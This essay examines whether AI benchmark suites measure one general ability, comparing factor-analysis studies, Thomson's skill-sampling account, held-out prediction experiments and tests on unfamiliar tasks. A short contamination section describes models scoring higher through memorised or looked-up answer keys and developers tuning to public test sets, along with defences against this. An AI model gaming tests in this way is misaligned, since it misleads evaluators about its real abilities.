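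Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs using rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (One paragraph of its analysis swaps the last two figures, apparently by mistake.) If the benchmarks mainly measured separate subjects, correlations between categories should be much lower than those within them. But some pairs had only five models in common, and Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates pushes correlations up. Its results for METR's time horizons run from a 2019 model to a late 2025 one, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

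### Why the number of factors differs

Studies with more tests tend to find more factors. A factor can appear only if several tests depend on it, so a study of five benchmarks could hardly find eight. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because HELM included tests of predicting text, and they point out that any factor analysis depends on which tasks it includes. Haznitrama and colleagues used ten benchmarks widely regarded as measures of a model's intelligence, so it isn't surprising that they found one factor.

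Researchers also use different rules for when to stop adding factors. Maimon and colleagues required their factors to account together for 85% of the variation, so a first factor that accounted for 75% could not be enough on its own. Kearns used parallel analysis, which keeps only the factors that are larger than those found in a table of random numbers with the same dimensions. Random numbers for thousands of models contain almost no accidental pattern, so even small factors pass, whereas only very large factors pass with 19 models.

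The same scores can also be described with or without a general factor. If two language tests and two mathematics tests each have a loading of 0.8 on a general factor, and a second factor has loadings of 0.3 for the language tests and −0.3 for the mathematics tests, then tests of the same kind correlate at 0.73 (0.8² + 0.3²) and tests of different kinds at 0.55 (0.8² − 0.3²). A language factor and a mathematics factor predict identical correlations if each test has a loading of about 0.78 on its own factor and 0.35 on the other. Switching between these descriptions is called a rotation, and no scores could show which is right. Maimon and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves the rotation open, and that some rotations make factors easier to interpret. The disagreement over whether scores reflect one general ability or several skills is therefore partly about presentation.

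Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures rather than counting factors, using models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. They preferred a structure with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. A structure with no connection between benchmarks reproduced the correlations worst, which is evidence that models' scores share something across benchmarks. However, that structure predicted held-out answers almost as well as the preferred one. The general factor explains why the benchmarks agree, but it adds little to predictions about one benchmark when some of the model's answers on it are already known.

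Krakauer looked for smaller factors under the dominant one by removing the first component and correlating the residuals. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer takes this as evidence of a split between reasoning and execution. But most of this result follows from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the removed component, so each model's residuals had to add up to about zero. If the residuals vary by similar amounts across benchmarks, their average correlation must be about −0.25, whatever the models' abilities. The two clearly positive correlations, one between two tests of hard reasoning and the other between school mathematics and coding, are better evidence of a split.

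### Thomson's alternative

Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, argued from 1916 onwards that Spearman's correlations did not require *g*. In a simple example, models have 1,000 separate skills, and being good at one has no connection with being good at any other. Each test draws on 700 of these skills, chosen at random, and a model's score is the sum of its strengths in those 700. Any two tests share about 490 skills, which is 70% of what goes into either score, so the scores correlate at about 0.7. Across 12 such tests, the first component accounts for about 72% of the variation, even though the example includes no general ability.

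These figures are close to what Ilić and Gignac found with their 12 benchmarks. *Measuring mental capacity*, which compares a modern version of Thomson's model with Spearman's, calls the two models statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply very different accounts of how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* also notes that sampled abilities produce the same correlation patterns as factor models.

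Kovacs and Conway (2019) trace the confusion to two senses of the word "explained". In the statistical sense, *g* explains the correlations because a researcher can reproduce them from the loadings. A psychological explanation would have to identify the processes that *g* stands for, and without that, *g* is only a summary of what the tests share. In the creativity study, for example, the factor accounted for a larger share of the variation than the one from ten general benchmarks, so the size of a factor doesn't show what the factor is. The researchers saw a threat to their result in the possibility that their factor was general capability under another name, though they report that it held up in their checks.

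Language-model benchmarks might overlap as much as Thomson's example requires, since almost every test requires a model to read instructions in English, keep track of details and draw simple inferences, whatever its subject. The example's random draw of skills is less realistic, because two coding tests surely have more skills in common than a coding test and a history quiz. That would explain why Epoch AI's correlations are somewhat higher within categories, but so would a general ability combined with a few specialised ones.

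Under Thomson's account, the common-ability claim is false, but the overall score is still useful. In the example, a model with a high average has many of the 1,000 skills, and the 12-test average would correlate at about 0.82 with a thirteenth test drawn the same way. Someone who only wants to know which model will probably do better on the next test doesn't need to know whether the scores reflect a common ability.

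Abilities might also help each other grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, which makes reading easier. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006) shows that such mutual benefits during development can produce positive correlations between all tests, with no general factor at the start.

### Burnham's two explanations

Burnham's essay for Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability explains the shared pattern in scores. This resembles Spearman's account. In the "contingent" one, developers improve many separate abilities at once, an explanation that applies more to commercial products than to people.

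Scores on different tests could correlate because of how the things being tested happen to be made. Expensive laptops, for example, tend to have faster processors, sharper screens and larger drives, so scores on tests of these parts would correlate strongly across the laptops on sale. The correlation would arise because manufacturers spend more on every part of an expensive machine, not because laptops have a general ability that makes their screens sharp.

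AI systems have varied in how broad their abilities are. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was better than any human player but could do nothing else. Early large language models, by contrast, learned to predict fairly unselected web text and then overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. Thomson's account adds a third possible explanation, and the three lead to different predictions.

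| Explanation | A test that developers did not prepare for | Extra training on one kind of task | Models built with equal effort and resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Scores follow the general ranking | All tasks improve | Scores still rise and fall together |
| Many skills that tests share | Scores follow the ranking if the test uses the same skills | Tasks that use the trained skills improve | Scores still rise and fall together |
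| Separate abilities improved at the same time | Scores have little to do with the ranking | Only that kind of task improves | Scores are mostly unrelated |

The truth could be a mixture of these explanations. A model could have one broad ability that matters for most tasks and a few others that developers have to train separately.

### Model size and release date

Larger models tend to score higher on everything, so size alone could produce a dominant factor. Kearns tested this with 4,395 models. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters, then subtracted the prediction from the real score. After this adjustment, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variation fell from about 62% to 49%. A few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. Kearns concludes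 that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for model size.

That conclusion is too strong, since three-quarters of the average correlation remained. Kearns's other evidence is that the dominant factor disappeared in a statistical model that included size. Three factors replaced it, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. But this statistical model also rescaled the scores to allow for S-shaped growth, in which scores rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. When Kearns rescaled the scores without including size, the split was 41%, 37% and 14%. So the rescaling broke up the dominant factor, and size made almost no difference. The new factors could also correlate with each other, so there may still be a general factor behind them.

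Whether to subtract the effect of size at all is a separate question. If children aged 5 to 15 took the same tests, their scores would correlate strongly, mostly because older children do better on everything. Subtracting the effect of age would shrink the correlations, but 15-year-olds would still be more able than 5-year-olds. Size may similarly cause a common ability in models. Kearns's adjustment shows that size accounts for part of the agreement between scores, which both sides could accept.

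Release date has a similar effect. In Krakauer's data, date accounted for 47% of the variation in scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond. If date were the only link between these two tests, they would still correlate at about 0.58 (the square root of 0.47 × 0.72). After Krakauer subtracted the date trend from every benchmark, all ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive, averaging 0.71. The first component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variation.

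Krakauer's adjustment doesn't remove differences in size, though, and Kearns's doesn't remove differences in date. Neither study measured how much developers spent on each model, which matters most in the contingent world. A company with a large budget could make a model that is better at everything than others of the same size and date by paying for more kinds of training. The large number of models is also weaker evidence than it appears. Hardy and colleagues note that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which supplied Kearns's data as well as theirs, are modified copies of a few base models.

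### Claudiness and targeted training

Burnham also analysed the scores behind Epoch AI's index, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, less than in most of the other studies, probably because the benchmarks were more varied. It weighted tests of science, programming, computer-aided design and games fairly evenly. Burnham estimated missing scores from similar cases, which tends to strengthen existing patterns.

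The second component was much smaller. It had large positive weights on tests in which a model does office work, operates a computer or plays the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights on two visual tests and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. It was named "Claudiness" because a colleague recognised Claude from the weights.

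Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without further investment. Burnham therefore counts Claudiness as evidence for the contingent world, but calls it weak because the component was barely larger than those in random data. The ten models also date from 2024 and 2025, and the pattern may have changed since. Still, in a purely deep world there would be no reason for one company's models to share a profile.

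Hardy and colleagues provide stronger evidence that developers can change abilities separately. They estimated how different kinds of training relate to the general factor and to the part of each benchmark's scores that the factor doesn't explain. Models with a chat template, a sign of training to follow instructions, were 1.82 units higher on the part specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions. But they were 1.03 units lower on the part specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about written stories, and slightly lower on the general factor. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues similarly found that instruction training was associated with better reasoning and worse language modelling. Both studies compared existing models rather than running experiments, so other differences between the models could explain the results.

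This training seems to affect which models rank highest more than it affects the overall order. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor alone, the new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

If developers now rely more on specialised training, the general factor should be weakening, and Krakauer reports that it is. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven released in the next six months, and 64% among four released after that. Krakauer accepts that the decline can't be confirmed statistically, and with so few models, a single unusual one could have caused it.

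### Scores on unfamiliar tests

To tell the two worlds apart, Burnham proposed finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general dimension. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to doing this with three tests that psychologists use on people. A model has to choose the missing piece in a grid of patterns, search boxes for hidden tokens without wasting moves, and sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Developers have little commercial reason to train a model to sort cards, though nobody outside the companies can be sure they haven't.

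Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. We would expect this if the shared pattern were a general ability, and it counts against the view that the pattern is contingent. With only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97, but even the low end is positive.

The pattern grids gave a different result when the models saw them as images. Across six models, scores on that version correlated at 0.09 with the benchmark average, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another set of visual puzzles. Only one of the 11 benchmarks in the average uses images. Thomson's account fits this result best, because a test that shares few skills with a mostly text-based suite should not follow the suite's ranking. The sample is too small to conclude much more, since a true correlation of 0.6 could easily have produced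 a figure as low as 0.09.

People averaged 81% on the image version of the grids and about 43% on a version made of symbols, whereas models generally did better with text than with images. A factor describes how the test-takers in a study differ from each other, so one that ranks models well may be a poor guide to how a model compares with a person.

### The best case for a common ability

The best evidence for a common ability comes from making models larger. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, which includes arguments, calculations and facts on almost every subject. Kearns's thesis describes earlier work in which larger models, trained this way on internet text, improved at a wide range of language tasks without developers having to work on each one separately.

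Hardy and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of model size by adjusting for who submitted each model and for its post-training. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 1.05 units in the general factor, and this relationship was very stable. The part specific to MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, rose by 0.52, while the parts specific to the other five benchmarks changed by 0.13 or less in either direction. Such a large change in the general factor, with little change in most of the specific parts, would be odd if the abilities were separate and each needed its own work.

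A defender of the common-ability claim can add that the correlations shrink but stay clearly positive after adjusting for size or date, and that models rank in mostly the same order on unfamiliar tests as they do overall. The shared pattern is therefore unlikely to be purely contingent, at least for the open models that make up most of the data. The case is weaker for recent commercial models, because their developers spend heavily on specialised training and publish little about it.

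The same evidence fits Thomson's account about as well. A larger network may learn more skills, and if every benchmark uses hundreds of them, all the scores will rise together. The shared pattern would then come from a large stock of reusable skills instead of a single ability. The difference hardly matters for many purposes, but it matters for predicting whether a model that has mastered every listed task will cope with a new one, which might need skills the model never learned.

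Scores alone can't distinguish these two accounts, but experiments on the models might. Kearns suggests intervening on a network's circuits linked to particular capabilities. Researchers could disable different parts of a model and rerun the whole suite each time. If the scores depend on a single ability, disabling the part responsible should lower all of them, and scores on the tests with the highest loadings should fall most. If they depend on many shared skills, each part should affect a different group of tests, and the groups should overlap heavily. Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, since disabling a model's ability to read English would also lower every score.

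## Whether suite results carry over to tasks left out

The domain claim and the open-ended claim both concern tasks that a suite doesn't contain, so researchers can test them directly. They hide some of a model's results, predict them from the rest, and check how accurate the predictions are. The test works in both of the cases Burnham describes, whether scores rise together because of one ability or because developers improve many abilities at once.

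### Hiding one benchmark at a time

Louis Yiven Zhu ran such a test for *One Capability or Many?*, using the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Ninety-six model configurations (a configuration is a model at one setting, such as a particular level of reasoning effort) had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the main analysis. Eight of the benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and instruction following. The other four, which Zhu calls economic, imitate paid work. GDPval consists of professional tasks, Terminal-Bench tests work at a computer's command line, and two tests from the τ-Bench family involve simulated customers.

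Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and split the 96 configurations into five groups. Using four of the groups, Zhu fitted a statistical formula relating the hidden score to the other eleven, then used it to predict the hidden scores of the fifth group. Zhu repeated this until every configuration had a prediction, and compared several kinds of input.

| What the formula used | Share of variance in hidden economic scores that it explained |
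|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 46% |
| Average of the other 11 scores | 77% |
| First of three factors only | 11% |
| All three factors | 81% |
| Three factors and facts about the model, such as its size | 80% |

The plain average did well. Its typical error was a little under half the standard deviation of the models' scores. A model predicted to beat another by a full standard deviation should score higher about 93% of the time. If the predicted gap is a quarter of that, the prediction should be right about 65% of the time. People who choose between leading models mostly face small gaps like this.

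Some of the 77% is also no help to a buyer comparing two large models from the same month. Release timing and scale alone explained 46% of the variance, because newer and larger models are better at most things. The average accounts for a little over half of the variance that timing and scale leave unexplained.

Using three factors raised the share to 81%, which suggests that the suite contains some structure that one number doesn't capture. The gain was small but fairly robust. It was about the same when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, and it appeared on most of the eight other benchmarks. But it appeared only with linear methods, which add up weighted inputs. With two tree-based methods, which group models by a series of thresholds, the three factors predicted worse than the average on all four economic benchmarks. The tree-based methods were less accurate overall, probably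 because 96 configurations are too few for them, so the linear result is the better guide. But the plan Zhu wrote before the data were captured didn't specify which method would decide the question.

The 11% for the first factor alone more likely reflects a problem in fitting the factor than the absence of a general ability. Zhu reports that the data only weakly determined the factor's direction, and the average, a cruder measure of overall strength, did far better.

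More seriously, Zhu never hid all four economic benchmarks together. When Terminal-Bench was hidden, the formula could still use Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, and each τ-Bench test could help predict the other. Zhu says that hiding all four would be a sharper test. The 77% therefore measures how well a suite predicts one more test of a kind it mostly already contains. It would probably be lower for a kind of work that the suite leaves out.

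### Standing and level

These percentages describe a model's standing relative to other models, but the domain claim is about the score to expect on the wider population of tasks. A suite can predict relative standing almost perfectly and still give a badly wrong estimate of that score, for example if the tasks left out are much harder.

Models' relative standing can also change when the suite's tests are nearly solved. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of problems from materials research, reports results for two models from Alibaba's Qwen family that scored 94.8% and 94.9% on an older materials test. On the new benchmark, their scores were 18.7 points apart. The older test was saturated, so it could not have predicted this gap.

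Models with close averages can also have different strengths. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on about 100 programming tasks in unfamiliar software projects. The scores of the two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, correlated at only 0.42 across tasks. They differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra ahead on six. Their averages are therefore a poor guide to which will do better on a particular job, even within programming.

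### Predicting 112 tasks from 16 questions

The WILD dataset allows a larger test of the same kind. For *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues ran 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They treated ten of the models as new and used the full results of the other 55 to estimate how hard each question is and which abilities it draws on. They repeated this for 20 random splits of the models.

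Their formula extends the one behind Epoch AI's index:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*G* + *S* − *D*)))

*G* is the model's general ability, and *D* and *α* are still the difficulty and the slope, but now for one question instead of a whole benchmark. The new term, *S*, adds the model's more specific abilities, each weighted by how much the question needs it. The method gives a new model one question at a time and updates its estimate of the model's abilities after each answer. It selects questions whose outcome is uncertain and that reveal most about how the model will perform on the tasks being predicted.

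After the new model had answered 16 questions, predictions for 112 tasks it had not attempted were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. After 128 questions, the average error was below 6 points. Some of this error is unavoidable because Krumdick and colleagues measured each hidden score on 128 questions. Even a prediction equal to the model's true success rate would typically miss the measured score by about three points. A version with a single ability did about as well after 16 questions, but after 128 questions the version with several abilities was more accurate on every task. This agrees with Zhu's finding that one number captures most of the differences between models and a few more add a little.

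Sixteen answers are enough because the other 55 models supply most of the information. The formula already includes the difficulty of every hidden question and only has to place the new model on the scale. The hidden tasks were therefore new only to the tested model, and the method couldn't predict scores on a task that no model had taken.

Many hidden tasks also closely resembled visible ones. MMLU's subjects make up 57 of the 163 tasks, so the method might use answers on high-school biology to predict a score on college biology. Most tasks were short and had clear right answers, and the main analysis excluded models trained to reason step by step. A preliminary check with one such model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found no significant loss of accuracy but covered only 16 tasks.

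These results support the domain claim for a population of short questions like those in existing benchmarks. They also suggest that very large suites contain more questions than this purpose requires. By choosing informative questions that required models to process little text, Krumdick and colleagues reached a 7-point error with 85% less text.

### Rating what each question demands

ADeLe, which rates how much of each of 18 abilities a question requires, can predict a model's results on questions that no model has seen. Researchers build a profile of the model by comparing the ratings with its right and wrong answers. To predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly, they rate that question and compare the ratings with the profile.

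The ADeLe Team tested this by predicting which questions each of 15 models would answer correctly. It measured accuracy as the chance that the method rates success as more likely on a question the model answered correctly than on one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The average across the 15 models was about 0.82 for new questions from tasks already in the profile and about 0.80 for questions from tasks left out of it.

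That drop is small, which is good evidence that the ratings capture something that carries over between tasks. But 0.80 still leaves many mistakes about individual questions, and the measure checks only whether the method orders questions correctly. The method could order them well and still be too optimistic about all of them. The models are also old, since the ADeLe Team developed the first version in early 2025 and acknowledges that much stronger models and agents have appeared since.

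The team also gives a reason to be careful with the factors Zhu used. A factor analysis won't find an ability that nearly every model has or nearly every model lacks, because the models' scores on it hardly differ. Holding out benchmarks from a suite can't reveal a weakness that all the models share and none of the benchmarks test, so researchers need different tasks to find such a weakness.

### Tasks unlike the suites

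*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found such a weakness in July. Its 17 visual tasks, such as counting the separate regions in a picture, require a viewer to keep looking back at different parts of an image. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved nine of the 85 problems, or 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, so an estimate based on its strong results on reasoning and coding leaderboards would have been far too high.

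However, models do well on some visual tests outside the usual suites. On *FlowBench* (November 2026), a test of spatial judgement with questions such as how many objects are near another one, GPT-6 Astra got 85.6% right, against 71.3% for people. The comparison is rough, since people and models answered different subsets of the questions. Still, it shows that a suite can leave out tasks that models do well on as well as tasks they do badly on, and outsiders can't tell which are which without testing.

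Another way to test models on unfamiliar material is to invent it. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* tested models on fictional languages described in ordinary English, without any examples of correct output. In one task, a model had to translate between two invented systems that used the same tense endings with different meanings. An ending that marked the past in one system marked the future in the other, so copying it gave the wrong answer. A harder version had about 17 rules and used mostly digits and punctuation, and its correct answers shared no characters with the instructions.

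Every model did better than random text on the easier translation, but their results on the harder one differed widely. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match with the answer key, the typical output of Qwen3 with step-by-step reasoning scored 0.65. GPT-4o, which had also done well on the easier translation, scored 0.06, and OLMo-2 and Llama-3 scored 0. Doing well on one unfamiliar task did not guarantee a decent result on a similar, harder one.

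This study is a weak guide to current models. GPT-4o dates from 2024. The researchers chose models to help them study how language models work and didn't try to include the best ones. They tested only four models, one of them in two modes, and didn't compare the results with the models' scores on established suites. The fictional languages therefore can't show how well suites predict performance on unfamiliar tasks in general.

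*LUDIUS* (2026) tests how models behave as household robots, and one part checks whether they follow social rules stated in the instructions. The researchers reversed the usual norms in 11 situations, for example by telling the model to serve children before elders. Seven leading models had a combined 57 passes with the normal rule, and in 56 of those cases the same model also passed with the reversed rule. Following one reversed rule is much easier than combining 17 new ones, so this is only modest evidence that these newer models would cope with the languages.

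### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that do well on hard exams can be trusted with easy tasks, as people usually can. It gives 18 models a set of 544 questions that people find simple. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants.

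The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. The drop was much larger for the weakest models, which scored up to 80 points lower than when one success in four tries was enough.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes two kinds of consistency that psychologists distinguish. Test-retest reliability is whether someone gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Parallel-forms reliability is whether they give equivalent answers to different versions of the question. If models lack both on a test, it can't predict their behaviour even within its own narrow setting, so their answers must be consistent before the results can carry over to anything else.

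Part of the gap is arithmetic, since a 97% chance of success on each independent try becomes an 89% chance of four successes in a row. The gap also varies by subject. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test using satellite images, requiring all three tries to be right lowered the six leading models' scores by 2.4 points on questions they could answer by calculating from recorded data, and by 6.8 points on questions that required mapping.

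Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, and extra reasoning time helped models much less there than on text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) also classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual tasks and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to drawing inferences from what an image shows, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Since suites consist mostly of text, they probably overstate how well models handle images.

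These scores don't show how often models fail at simple tasks in general, though. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required that a failure look absurd, and they took their categories from failures that people had shared on social media. If models fail on 20 of 1,000 simple questions, a test built this way would contain only those 20. The 73% figure has the same problem, because the test excluded any kind of text question that the five models always answered correctly.

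The same process shaped Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest well-known test. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), the organisers rejected any question that a leading model could answer. GPT-4o's later score of 2.7% reflected this selection as much as the model's lack of knowledge.

The best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on one try, which is a good result because the researchers had picked questions that models get wrong. The difference is partly because most of the panel's models were older than the top-scoring ones. The inference that people draw from exams now mostly holds for the best models on single attempts at simple tasks, but the single-try score is misleading for work where every attempt has to succeed.

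### Contamination

All these tests rely on models not having seen the answers already. Such contamination can raise a model's score without improving its ability to do new tasks. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a quarter of a test and gets 60% of the rest right, as it would on new questions. It scores 70%. A rival that has memorised nothing scores 65%, and would score the same on new questions. The contaminated model ranks first on the test even though its rival would do better on new questions.

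Hiding part of a suite and predicting the hidden scores from the rest doesn't necessarily reveal whether a model was trained on the tests. If the training data included both the hidden and visible benchmarks, the model would do well on both and the prediction would succeed. Many of the tests in WILD are public and old, including SQuAD from 2016 and MMLU from 2020, so both groups could easily have been in the training data.

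A model can also look up the answers during the test. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) used exams with public questions and answer keys, and tested models through a website where they may have been able to search the web. Scores didn't depend on the year of the exam, which is mildly reassuring because older exams have had more time to leak into training data. But the paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule out memorisation, and recommends treating the scores as upper bounds on what models could do without looking anything up.

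Testers can guard against inflated scores in several ways. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) describes a private set of extra questions. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer has probably tuned it to the public set, deliberately or not. *JFinBench* (2026) draws on the latest Japanese finance exams and can be refreshed with newer ones. It also gives zero to any attempt in which a model using tools came across the answer key.

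In the study of fictional languages, researchers instead searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. This is a good check for a model such as OLMo-2, whose training data are open. Outsiders can't search the data behind GPT-4o, so for that model the researchers had to rely mainly on how strange the tasks were.

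How much contamination matters depends on what the results are used for. *One Capability or Many?* cites a related study by Zhu, which built a price index for AI from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but shifted the estimated yearly change in the index by 0.49 log points, a factor of about 1.6. Contamination that affects most models similarly does little harm to a ranking, but much more to claims about the pace of progress or how well a model would do on new questions.

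### Achievements outside any suite

Some of the best evidence of what models can do comes from sources other than test scores. Kelly and colleagues begin their paper with two examples from 2026. The first is progress, made with AI help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The second is a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the proof with the company's model Claude.

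Contamination can't explain such a proof, because the problem had been open for more than a century and there was no solution to train on. The proof is therefore stronger evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar problems than a high score on any fixed list of questions. Scale AI's account of Humanity's Last Exam says that even high accuracy on the test would not by itself suggest "autonomous research capabilities". A new proof of a famous conjecture comes much closer to showing them, although an expert guided the approach.

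A model's success in mathematics is limited evidence of general capability. People announce successful attempts more often than failed ones, so outsiders can't work out a success rate. Mathematics also has an unusual advantage over fields such as law and teaching, because a computer can check each step and a model can discard failed attempts until one works. Leading models that appeared in the same year still sometimes miscounted coffee mugs.

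The proof is evidence that models are capable, but not that suite scores predicted this. People who cite it in defence of a suite would need to show, for example, that models with higher scores went on to solve more open problems than models with lower ones. That comparison is possible in principle, but someone would have to record the scores before the discoveries, give several models the same open problems and the same amount of help, and publish the failures as well as the successes.
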